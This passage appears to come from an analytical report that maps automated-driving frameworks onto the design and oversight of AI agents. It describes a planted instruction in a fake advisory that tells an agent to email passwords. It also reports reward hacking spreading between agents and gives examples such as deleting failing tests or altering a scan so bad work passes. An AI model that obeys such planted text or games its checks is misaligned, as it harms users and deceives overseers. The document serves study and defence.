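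**Comprehension.** *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) found that agents often received evidence of a fault and did not question it. Kraishan ran six models through 24 tasks, introducing at most one fault per run. Some faults produced an error message, while others returned a normal-looking result with wrong contents, such as a number that was 20 to 60 percent off. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message and 58.8% of runs with a wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of runs with no introduced fault. Relative to that baseline, an error message raised the rate by 64.5 percentage points and a wrong value by only 32.

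Adding an instruction to check each result made no difference. Models that reasoned before answering noticed fewer faults than their ordinary counterparts and changed their plans more often, but reasoning had no overall effect on recovery. Kraishan tested fairly small or old models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so the exact rates probably don't apply to today's best agents.

The pattern does seem to persist in stronger models, however. Yang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on ToolMaze, which introduces similar faults:

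| Fault | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 70.00% |
| Temporary, with an error message | 67.25% |
| Permanent, with an error message | 26.75% |
| Temporary, with a wrong result and no message | 16.75% |
| Permanent, with a wrong result and no message | 14.00% |

An agent can recover from either kind of temporary fault by calling the tool again, so the difference of about 50 points between them is probably due mostly to whether the agent notices the fault. The score for permanent faults with an error message is low for a different reason. The agent knows about the fault but has to find another way to finish the task. This is a failure to respond, so better monitoring would not help.

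Other studies also suggest that agents miss the meaning of evidence they have. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) changed the environments of agents that work through a command line, and found that the agents often came across evidence of the change without working out its cause. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), agents described their environment before and after a change, and gave the same description both times in 36.3% of eligible cases. GPT-6-Luna did so in 65.6%.

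**Projection.** An agent with 30 minutes of access left and a 40-minute test to run needs to realise, before it is refused access, that the test won't finish in time. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a study of emergency services, describes the typical sign of poor projection as reacting to events rather than preparing for them.

Agents also need to allow for their own slowness, as Gaia2's tasks with deadlines show. When Froger and colleagues stopped the clock while the model was thinking, GPT-5's score on these tasks rose from 0.0% to 34.4%. It could do about a third of them but took too long. The result doesn't show whether GPT-5 misjudged how long it would take or had no faster way to work.

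An assessor could borrow Endsley's method by pausing an agent halfway through a job and asking which version of the library is safe, whether anyone else has edited the file, and when its access expires. *BlindToChange* suggests that asking might prompt the agent to check, so it would be better to question a copy that has the same record but no tools, and then let the original continue undisturbed.

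### Planted instructions as misclassified events

In the earlier example, a fake advisory contains a malicious sentence telling the library agent to email the company's passwords to a stranger. An agent that obeys has detected the sentence and recognised it as an instruction, but at the third stage it has wrongly classified the sentence as a request from someone entitled to make one.

A self-driving car also has to work out whose gestures to follow. *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (Koopman and Fratrik, 2019) lists police stops and civilians directing traffic among the events such a car may meet. A police officer usually has a uniform and a marked vehicle, but everything reaches a language model as text in the same record, so the manager's request and the sentence in the advisory may look equally official.

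Agents often don't suspect that anything is wrong with their inputs. *AgentPerturb* (2026) examined 30 failed runs by one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Researchers had altered the inputs in each run, and the model had succeeded without the alteration. In 27 of the runs, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong, and it didn't suspect tampering in any of the 30. Because the sample included only failed runs, it doesn't show how often the model notices such alterations in general, but it does suggest that an agent's failure to report a problem is poor evidence that its inputs are sound.

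A designer should therefore base an instruction's authority on its source, not its wording. Text from a web page, a file or a tool has no authority of its own, even if it claims to come from the manager. Passing text along can disguise its origin, as happened with the notification agent in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test.

Under this rule, the agent can still use an advisory's recommendations. If the manager has asked it to fix the vulnerability, and the advisory recommends that companies also replace their stored passwords, the agent can replace them when the assignment covers that and propose doing so when it doesn't. Emailing the passwords to a stranger would be outside the assignment, no matter who wrote the instruction.

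### Waymo's cars in a closed construction zone

In November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), another Waymo car appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers slow or hold back the vehicles behind them. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, effective 11 November. Waymo then paused freeway driving throughout the United States, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). It had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas.

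The cars' location doesn't show which stage of OEDR failed. They could have failed to detect the cones, or detected them without recognising a closure. They could also have recognised the closure but treated their own lane as open, or recognised all of this too late to leave. Each explanation calls for a different repair, from better sensors to earlier planning. The traffic break looks more like a classification problem. An officer who drives a patrol car slowly on purpose is giving other drivers an order, but a system that recognised only a slow vehicle could decide to pass it, as it would normally be right to pass a slow lorry.

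The failure at the closures was also a repeat. The DMV told KQED that it had already imposed restrictions and corrective measures after similar incidents on 18 May. Three cars entered the same closure, which should concern anyone who runs several copies of an agent. Copies of the same software are likely to miss the same things, so a second copy may be poor at catching what the first one misses.

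Announcing an event reduces the need to recognize it. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that let local emergency officials send manufacturers a temporary "do not enter" zone. Cars inside the zone have to leave, and others have to stay out. A company can similarly notify its agents when it halts releases. But announcements only cover what somebody thought to announce, and a road crew may put out its cones before anyone updates a map.

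### Can anyone list the events?

A sceptic could object that OEDR makes sense for driving because roads contain a familiar set of things, such as cars, cyclists and signs, whereas software has no such set. A file can have any content, a message can contain any request, and a new tool can fail in a new way. Without a list of possible events, nobody can say whether an agent handles them all.

The contrast with driving is weaker than it seems. Koopman and Fratrik include parades, funeral processions, draft animals and endangered species in their list of things a car may encounter, and add that any such list is unlikely to be complete. The list already included construction crews seven years before the incident on Route 101, so listing an event does not ensure that a car will recognise it.

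A designer can limit the events an agent must handle by giving it an operational design domain (ODD), as carmakers do for their features. The library agent might have access to only five things: the service's code, its tests, the release system, the security advisory, and messages from the manager and the security officer. Each can change, disappear, become inaccessible or respond too slowly. That makes 20 combinations, few enough for the designer to decide how the agent should detect and respond to each. A message could still contain anything, so the agent also needs a default response for whatever doesn't fit, such as stopping to ask. The car that stopped for an empty bag used a similar default.

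A feature still has to detect events outside its ODD. In an example from SAE International, a feature designed only for well-maintained freeways that are not under construction has to detect roadworks so that it can determine when to stop driving. The boundary can also depend on how long a condition lasts. In another SAE example, a Level 3 feature that needs visible lane lines handles a short faded stretch by following the vehicle ahead and using a map, but prompts the user to take over when a later gap lasts longer. An agent could likewise wait out a two-minute outage of the release system but contact the manager if the outage lasts an hour.

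The reply works least well for a general assistant that can use its owner's email, browser and credit card. Its domain includes almost anything that can happen online, so the list of events would have no useful limit. The vendor could restrict the assistant's access for particular jobs and list the events for each job. Without such limits, no one could check a claim that the assistant handles every event that matters.

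## Choosing which functions to automate and which to leave to people

A Level 1 feature steers or controls speed, a Level 2 feature does both, and the driver does the rest of the dynamic driving task (DDT). With a Level 2 feature, the driver's hands and feet may have little to do for long stretches. But the driver still has to do whatever detection and response the feature doesn't, which includes noticing the feature's mistakes in time to correct them. The level number doesn't indicate whether a person can keep that up for an hour.

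At these levels, the driver does whatever engineers could not automate, and nobody designed those remaining tasks as a job. In 1983, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers of automated factories and power plants had likewise left operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, and added the task of monitoring the machine, which people do badly over long periods. A company could easily do the same with a software agent. If it gives the agent every function the agent can perform, its developers may end up approving requests, reading code they did not write and repairing outages they did not cause.

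### Comparing people with machines

The oldest method of function allocation compares people with machines. In 1951, a group led by the American psychologist Paul Fitts published a list of what each did better, as part of a report on air traffic control. According to the list, people were better at:

- noticing faint lights and sounds;
- perceiving patterns;
- improvising;
- remembering a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part;
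- reasoning from particular cases to general rules;
- exercising judgement.

Machines were better at applying force quickly and precisely, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once. A designer using the list gives each function to whichever is better at it, people or machines.

Parts of the list are out of date. Language models perceive patterns and improvise, while many agents are poor at keeping to a deadline, even though a simple timer can track one. Fitts's group said it was writing about the machines of its day, so this is a reason to revise the list but keep the method.

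Nehemiah Jordan made a deeper objection in 1963. To compare a person with a machine, designers have to describe the function in terms that apply to both, such as speed or accuracy. But once they have described it that precisely, engineers can usually build a machine to do it better. A designer who applies the comparison consistently will therefore keep replacing people until people are left with only the functions nobody has specified. Jordan concluded that people and machines complement each other and that designers should stop treating them as competitors for the same work.

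Comparing people with machines can rule out bad divisions of work, although Jordan was right that it cannot produce a complete one. For example, an agent that usually fails to write working code for a particular system should not write that code alone, even if the rest of the division works well.

### Four stages and ten levels

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a more detailed method. As *What to Automate* (2013) summarises it, a designer chooses both a type and a level of automation. The type is the part of human information processing that the machine supports, and the level is how the person and the machine divide control. There are four types, which follow one another as stages. For the release of the new version in the library example, they would be:

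1. **Information acquisition:** collecting the test results and the service's error rate.
2. **Information analysis:** working out from these whether the new version is ready.
3. **Decision and action selection:** choosing whether to release it.
4. **Action implementation:** deploying it.

For the third stage, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens adapted a scale of ten levels that Sheridan had helped to devise in the 1970s:

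1. The computer offers no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion, then carries it out.
7. It acts, and then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
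10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

Levels 5 and 6 have opposite results when nobody answers. If the agent asks for approval to release a new version while the manager is on a plane, the old version keeps running at level 5, but the agent releases the new one at level 6.

The stages are useful because a designer can automate each one to a different degree. The agent could collect and analyse the results by itself, a person could decide whether to release the new version, and the agent could then deploy it. A single figure for how automated the release is would not show this division.

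Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens recommend that designers choose the levels by first considering the effects on people, including workload, awareness of what is going on, overreliance on the machine, and loss of skill. Designers then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious a wrong outcome would be.

### How automation changes the work

Sidney Dekker and David Woods objected in 2002 that both the lists and the levels treat functions as if they stayed the same when a machine took them over from a person. Automating a function changes the work around it, because someone has to set the machine up, keep track of what it is doing and interpret its results.

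In the library example, a developer who edits the code by hand also learns why the old code depended on the old library. If the agent edits it, the developer has to work this out later by reading the changes. Understanding someone else's edit is a new function that isn't among the twenty. Dekker and Woods therefore wanted designers to ask how people and automation can work together, rather than which should perform each function.

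This is a good warning, but it doesn't tell a designer how to divide anything. In 2014, Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett reviewed the research on function allocation and set out five requirements that are easier to apply:

1. Each person or machine can perform every function it has.
2. Each can perform its whole set of functions together.
3. The division needs only a reasonable amount of teamwork.
4. The division suits the way the work changes over time.
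5. The division results from deliberate design decisions.

Fitts's list covers only the first requirement. The tasks left to the driver at Level 2 may not meet the second, because a person who can watch the road for a minute cannot necessarily do so for an hour with nothing else to do.

### Dividing the library job

Suppose the company tries its agent on several similar jobs. The agent reads, searches, edits and tests well, but it often misses colleagues' changes (function 12), loses track of the time (14) and sometimes accepts a broken service as working (18). The company gives these three functions to the manager, who also settles what counts as finished (2), decides what gives way in a conflict (15) and answers the agent's request for approval (16). The agent does everything else.

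This division meets Feigh and Pritchett's first requirement, since the manager can compare two files and read a clock. It fails the second because colleagues may edit the code at any time during the week, and the manager has other work. The manager also has to approve a release without having seen how the agent produced it.

The division also makes teamwork harder. The manager notices conflicting changes but the agent reconciles them, so every conflict requires a message and an explanation. The division works better in quiet periods than near a deadline, when a failed test could force a choice between missing the deadline and interrupting the manager in a meeting. Finally, nobody designed the manager's role, which combines the functions that belong to the manager anyway with those the agent did badly.

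A better division gives some functions to ordinary software, much as SAE International gives the rest of the vehicle a role of its own. The company could revise its division as follows:

| Function | First division | Revised division |
|---|---|---|
| 2 settle what counts as finished; 15 decide what gives way | Manager, whenever the question arises | Manager, in one conversation before the work starts |
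| 12 notice a conflicting change | Manager | Ordinary software alerts the agent to every edit of the same files, and the agent judges whether it conflicts |
| 14 keep track of the time | Manager | Ordinary software adds the hours left to the agent's record at every step |
| 16 get approval for the release | Agent asks the manager | Agent asks a developer who maintains the service |
| 18 check the running service | Manager | Ordinary software compares the error rate with last week's and alerts the developer |

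The manager now makes two decisions, both at the start. The developer approves the release and would also have to repair the service, so the same person has the authority, the knowledge and a reason to read the changes carefully. The revised division has drawbacks, because someone has to set up the alerts and the manager has to decide in advance about a conflict that may never occur.

### When the automation fails

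A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared two or more degrees of automation in areas such as aviation and process control. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the systems from least to most automated and the results from lowest to highest. They then calculated how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 (more automation always went with a lower result) to +1 (more automation always went with a higher one).

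| Measure | Experiments | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and a person took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people reported it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally improved performance while the automation worked, and worsened performance after it broke down. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls further. The pattern was much stronger in the six experiments that compared a machine that only analysed information with one that also chose or recommended an action. In those experiments, the average agreement between the degree of automation and performance was +0.68 in normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. The second figure comes from very few experiments, because not all six included a breakdown. Both figures measure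 how consistently performance got better or worse, not by how much.

Most participants in the meta-analysis were students, and only three of its experiments used experts. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2019) tested for the predicted trade-off with expert operators in a full nuclear power plant simulator and did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the meta-analysis, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had not properly tested the prediction. In a related exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that anyone could predict performance in a complex system from experiments like those in the meta-analysis.

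The doubts are reasonable, and an agent's supervisor may have more time to recover than a pilot or a plant operator. But the meta-analysis is still a good reason to involve a person in choosing actions if that person may have to take over. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes an experiment that also supports this. A computer found and identified targets, and the pilot made the final decision to fire. People responded faster to a separate monitoring task under this arrangement than under full automation.

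### Drivers who supervise

Partial driving automation is probably the largest test so far of people supervising machines. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, funded by American insurers, and the Highway Loss Data Institute studied crashes and insurance claims for Nissan and BMW cars with partial automation. They found little evidence that it prevented crashes. Automatic emergency braking, which does not change the driver's role, has a much better record.

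This doesn't mean partial automation causes crashes. A feature could have no overall effect because it steers well but makes its driver less attentive, or because it does neither. Experiments have not settled which is closer to the truth. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed. In some studies, partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while in others the workload was about the same as in manual driving. Some studies also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often.

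### One person and several agents

A Level 2 driver supervises one car, but people often run several agents at once. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, manage at least three agents simultaneously at some point each week. The figures are much higher inside OpenAI, where agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). More than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak, on average.

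A researcher who spent an eight-hour day watching agents could therefore spend about ten and a half minutes on each hour of the agents' work. At that rate, the researcher can't supervise them as continuously as a Level 2 driver has to supervise a car, and can only look in occasionally or review the results.

OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration* examined tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In more than half of those that agents completed successfully over the previous six months, a person intervened at least once. The count doesn't separate corrections of serious mistakes from new ideas a researcher had halfway through, so it is better evidence that agents need steering than that they need continuous supervision.

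### Ability varies by function

Reports of an agent's success rate often combine many kinds of work. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) also looked at kinds of work separately. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that from August to mid-October, agents succeeded without human intervention at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

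These agents came from the same company and worked for the same researchers. A company that asked only whether its agents were good enough to work alone would get the wrong answer for one of these functions. Agents were better at monitoring here, a job people have traditionally kept when machines took over the rest.

Agents' abilities also change quickly. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated share that agents completed unaided rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the increase may have come from researchers learning what to delegate. The 79% and the 25% call for the same caution, because researchers chose which tasks to give to agents. A company that handed over every task of one kind might see a lower rate. Whatever caused the increase, a division of work based on last spring's abilities may already be out of date, so the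 company should set a date for reviewing it.

### When delegating saves time

We can use a success rate to work out whether delegating a function saves a person time. Suppose the task takes M minutes by hand, the agent succeeds with probability p, and reviewing the agent's work takes R minutes. Assume for now that the review catches every failure and that the person then does the task by hand. Writing the request takes no time worth counting. The person spends R minutes every time and a further M minutes whenever the agent fails:

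Average time with the agent = R + (1 − p)M

This is less than M when:

R < pM

Delegating a task that takes two hours by hand saves time if review takes less than about 95 minutes at a 79% success rate, or less than 30 minutes at 25%. For a task of any length, the limit is the manual time multiplied by the success rate.

The result doesn't change if the person sends failed work back to the agent instead of doing it by hand. With a 25% chance of success each time, the agent needs four attempts on average, so the person reviews four results. That saves time only if the four reviews take less than two hours, or 30 minutes each. In practice, a task the agent has failed once is probably harder than average, so a second attempt is less likely to succeed than the first.

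An average across functions can hide a loss. Suppose every review takes 45 minutes. At the separate rates, delegating a monitoring task saves the person about 50 minutes, but delegating a serving-code task wastes 15. At the overall rate of 46%, delegation saves time if review takes less than 55 minutes, so delegating everything would seem worthwhile. Time the person spends steering the agent also counts towards the limit, along with the review.

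Reviewers don't catch every failure, and this matters most where the agent fails often. Suppose they miss one failure in ten, and each missed failure eventually takes ten hours to put right. The average failure then costs 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8 hours, or 168 minutes:

| Function | Chance of failure | Average time lost to failures | Time left for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 21% | 35 minutes | 85 minutes |
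| Writing serving code | 75% | 126 minutes | None |

For the serving code, failures alone take up more than the two hours the task would take by hand, so delegating the task wastes time no matter how fast the review is.

The calculation also assumes that someone can review the work without redoing it. This is more plausible for code, which a reviewer can read and test, than for monitoring. If an agent watches a training run for eight hours and reports no problems, the reviewer may have to go through all eight hours of records to find out whether the agent missed one. Monitoring has the higher success rate, but its failures may be harder to catch. A company could test the agent by introducing known faults into some of the runs, which is much quicker than repeating all the agent's work.

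### Review as a bottleneck

When a developer saves time by delegating work, a colleague may have to spend more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI within a year. Output was measured by the number of merged pull requests, meaning those accepted into the company's software. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

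The company reached the goal after ten months. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and adjusted for general trends using co-workers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once, so they could not tell how much of it was due to AI.

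Total pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. Review changed in several ways:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Approval by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| A review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

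People commented on more pull requests than before, even though they commented on a smaller share, because the total had grown so much. But the number of pull requests with no human review grew roughly ninefold. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 by the end, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99.

Pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge, after adjusting for size. They received slightly more comments but did not go through more rounds of revision. This fits a shortage of reviewers better than it fits bad code, although the labelled changes may also have been harder in ways that the records don't show.

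The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones did not rise, and developers were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. He et al. are cautious about concluding that much of the old review was unnecessary, because these measures miss many defects, outages and later maintenance problems. Their study covers a single company with unlimited AI budgets, so its gain in output is probably larger than most companies would get. But it clearly shows that counting finished work can hide a large change in how much of that work anyone has read.

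### Whole functions or shared ones

The experience of supervisors is a strong argument for handing over whole functions. If the agent does all of a function, nobody has to watch it for hours in case it makes a mistake, and the person's part can be a job that makes sense by itself. Adding a person to every step may also achieve very little. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of developers' experiences, warns that the extra load can cause fatigue and lead people to review superficially or not at all. It also describes a company, StrongDM, that has taken people out of code review entirely and whose instructions to agents include "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

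The strongest argument for sharing functions between people and agents is that agents fail at some of them too often, or do too much damage when they fail. When agents succeed at writing serving code only 25% of the time, nobody should let them put it straight into use. People who take no part in a function also lose their knowledge of it, and they may have to step in when the agent fails. Others argue that people have to remain accountable for the software, which is difficult if they have never looked at it.

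Each argument is right about different functions. A company can hand over a whole function if the agent does it reliably, a failure becomes obvious without anyone watching, and someone can undo the result. Finding every copy of the library nearly meets these conditions, because an ordinary scan of the finished software will reveal a copy the agent missed. Editing the code qualifies if the tests cover what customers do, though a company might still want a person to read any change that affects payments.

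When a function fails one of these conditions, splitting it into two stages is better than having a person watch all of it. The Rundown AI describes an example from Anthropic in which its model Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer had only that decision to make and could base it on the diagnosis and test results. A Level 2 driver has no set point at which to decide, because the system can make a mistake at any time and the driver then has only seconds to respond.

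An approval step can still become a formality. About half of the pull requests at He and colleagues' company had a person's approval but no comment. Some of those reviewers may have read every line, but the records don't show which ones did. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how thorough review should be, deciding in advance which changes can go through without human review, and keeping track of code that people no longer read. A company that follows this advice will need fewer approvals, so reviewers can spend longer on each.

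Even a well-designed approval step gives the developer little practice at releasing software, so loss of skill needs a separate remedy. The developer who approves the library release could occasionally do one by hand when nothing is wrong. This would take longer than letting the agent do it, but the developer would then know how to release or restore a version during an outage.

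## Deciding whether checking and reporting belong to the core task

In the revised division of the library job, the agent tests its own code and fixes what fails, ordinary software watches the running service, a developer approves the release, and the agent reports the outcome to the manager. A vendor could describe much of this as the agent "checking its work", but that phrase covers three different activities:

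- **Correction** is finding and repairing mistakes while the work is still going on.
- **Acceptance** is judging whether the result is good enough to use.
- **Reporting** is telling the principal what the agent did, including what it left undone.

Suppose the new version of the library rounds prices differently, so that some customers would pay a cent more. An agent that notices this and adjusts the code has corrected a mistake. If it decides that a cent doesn't matter and carries on, it has accepted a result on the manager's behalf. If it then writes that everything works as before, its report is wrong. An agent can correct mistakes well but report badly, so designers have to decide separately whether correcting mistakes, accepting results and reporting belong to the core task.

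### What a car monitors while it drives

SAE International distinguishes four kinds of monitoring in section 3.18 of the 2021 text. Who does the monitoring depends on the level:

| Object of monitoring | Levels 1 and 2 | Level 3 | Levels 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road and traffic | Driver | System | System |
| Condition of the vehicle | Driver notices faults | User notices obvious faults | System |
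| Performance of the automation | Driver | System | System |
| The user | Mainly useful at Level 2 | Useful | Little need |

One of SAE's examples is a faulty brake that pulls the car to the left in slow traffic. With a Level 2 feature, the driver sees the car leaving its lane and either corrects it or switches the feature off. A Level 4 system detects the deviation, corrects it and continues in a reduced mode until it can stop safely.

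The third row is closest to an agent checking its own work. SAE defines this kind of monitoring as evaluating whether the system is performing its part of the dynamic driving task (DDT) appropriately. From Level 3 up, the system both evaluates its own driving and responds to what it finds, so correction is part of the task. The levels describe what a system is designed to do, so a particular car may still miss its own mistakes.

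The system also does some reporting. When a radar sensor fails, a Level 3 system prompts the user to take over and slows down in the meantime. Even a Level 1 feature displays a warning when a broken camera forces it to switch off. The division of roles depends on these messages because a person has to act on them immediately. But J3016 doesn't give the system a role in judging whether its driving is good enough for public roads or in reporting a crash to the authorities.

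### Who judges the driving and who reports a crash

SAE issued its metrics for judging an automated system's driving in a separate document, J3237, on 20 August 2025. According to SAE International's *Dynamic Driving Task Assessment (DA) Metrics for Automated Driving Systems* (2025), a developer can use them in testing, and an outside evaluator can add up the measurements over many situations on the road. SAE does not recommend thresholds, so whoever applies the metrics has to choose them until regulators or the industry settle on some. SAE has separated the task, the ways of measuring it and the decision about what counts as good enough. The metrics do not cover fallback, so a good result would not show that a system handles its own failures well.

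NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, makes companies responsible for crash reports. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving Level 2 features or automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5). The details below come from NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a May notice in which the regulator kept the order unchanged and said it planned to make it a permanent rule.

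A company has to report a crash if the automation was engaged at the time or within the 30 seconds before. It must report within five days if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or the vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For Levels 3 to 5, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle had to be towed, and many less serious crashes go into a monthly report. NHTSA's reason for the broader duty at these levels is that the system performs the entire DDT without a driver.

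A company must report a crash once it learns of it from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts, so the duty does not depend on the car noticing the crash. However, the report still comes from the company whose product crashed. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised the order for not meaningfully addressing underreporting. Near misses are also exempt, so a company does not have to report a driverless car that enters a closed construction zone and leaves without hitting anything.

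UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a data recorder that stores when the system switched on or off, prompted the driver to take over, or began an emergency manoeuvre. Investigators can use these records to establish whether a person or the system was driving, without relying on either one's explanation. The newer UN regulation for automated driving systems would also make manufacturers responsible for monitoring their vehicles in use and reporting on them.

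In driving, then, correction and urgent messages are part of the task, while acceptance and reports to the authorities are not. This precedent is weaker for acceptance than for correction, because assessors judge a driving system over many trips, whereas a company may have to accept each piece of an agent's work before using it. Also, a taxi passenger can see whether the car has arrived, but the manager of the booking service cannot see whether a vulnerable copy of the library is still running.

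### The case for counting all three

Checking for success is part of the agent's core task because the agent itself decides when to end its loop. If it stops too early, the manager gets an unfinished upgrade, and if it never recognises success, it keeps spending money. In hierarchical task analysis, too, an operation includes the feedback that shows when it is complete.

Leaving all checking out of the core task would also make the levels misleading, because a vendor could claim that its agent performs the whole task even if a developer had to find and repair every mistake. That agent would be more like a Level 2 driving feature, where the driver does the monitoring.

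There is a similar argument for including reporting. The manager can't decide what to drop or postpone before Friday without knowing that the deadline is at risk, and the developer can't sensibly approve a release without knowing what changed. For a small job such as renaming a file, though, an independent check may take more work than the job itself.

These arguments show that an agent has to judge its own work, but not that its judgement should determine whether anyone uses the result. Similarly, a student has to decide when an essay is finished, but an examiner grades it.

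### Three kinds of independence

Engineers have long had a standard for checking software and other systems, IEEE 1012, which distinguishes three kinds of independence for the people who do the checking:

- **Technical independence** means that the checkers did not develop the system and form their own understanding of the problem.
- **Managerial independence** means that a separate organisation decides what to check, how and when.
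- **Financial independence** means that the developers do not control the checkers' budget.

All three apply to the library job. The developer who approves the release has little technical independence if they read only the agent's summary, because they inherit its interpretation of the request. They would have more if they started from the manager's message and looked at the changes themselves. A check has no managerial independence if the agent, or a manager worried about Friday, can skip it. And if an orchestrator uses one computing budget for both the work and the checking, it can reduce the checking whenever the work runs over.

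By these criteria, a crash report from a manufacturer is only partly independent. The company does not have to rely on what its software reports, but the people who prepare the crash report work for the company that made the software.

### How shared errors get through

The figures in this example are illustrative. An agent does 100 jobs and gets 20 of them wrong. A checker then looks at every result, rejects the errors it finds and never rejects good work:

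| Share of errors missed | Wrong results accepted | Wrong results among all accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 2 | 2 of 82, or 2.4% |
| Six tenths | 12 | 12 of 92, or 13.0% |

The first checker leaves 2% of all jobs wrong but accepted, and the second leaves 12%. The second checker could do that badly without being careless. Suppose 10 of the agent's errors are slips, such as a mistyped version number, and the other 10 come from misunderstanding requests. A checker that shares those misunderstandings will miss all 10 of the resulting errors. If it catches 8 of the 10 slips, it misses 12 errors in total.

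Repeating the same check barely helps. A second checker with the same misunderstanding would catch most of the remaining slips and reduce the wrong results from 12 to about 10.4, but adding more checkers like it could never bring them below 10. A checker that interpreted the request independently and missed a tenth of errors, whatever their cause, would reduce the 12 to 1.2.

A company can find out which kind of checker it has by planting known errors. If it plants 20, it would expect the first checker to miss about 2 and the second about 12. The errors have to include misunderstandings as well as slips, because if all 20 were slips, the second checker would miss only about 4.

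### Do models notice their own mistakes?

In 2025, Ken Tsui inserted identical errors into language models' own output and into text from a user to test whether the models corrected both equally readily. Across 14 models, the average "blind spot" was 64.5%, meaning that models often failed to correct errors in their own output that they could correct in a user's text. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the blind spot.

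The models therefore had much of the ability they needed but did not use it unprompted. This supports keeping correction inside the core task and designing a trigger for it, such as a failed test. Tsui tested models that did not reason at length before answering, so the rate is probably lower for today's agents.

Using a different model as the checker partly solves the problem. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Also in 2025, Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

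These studies mostly used questions with fixed answers, so their figures don't directly give the miss rate for a week of software work. Still, they make it unsafe to assume that a second model's errors are unrelated to the first's. An ordinary scan of the finished software for vulnerable versions may be a better check than another language model, because the scan doesn't interpret the manager's request.

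Agents that work together can also spread cheating to one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a neighbour that cheated also cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If agents in a team check each other's submissions, it would be a serious mistake to treat their verdicts as independent.

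### Passing a check without doing the job

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. For example, the library agent could delete the failing test, or change the scan so that it no longer looks for the vulnerable versions. This is especially a problem for acceptance, because an agent that can influence the check can get bad work accepted.

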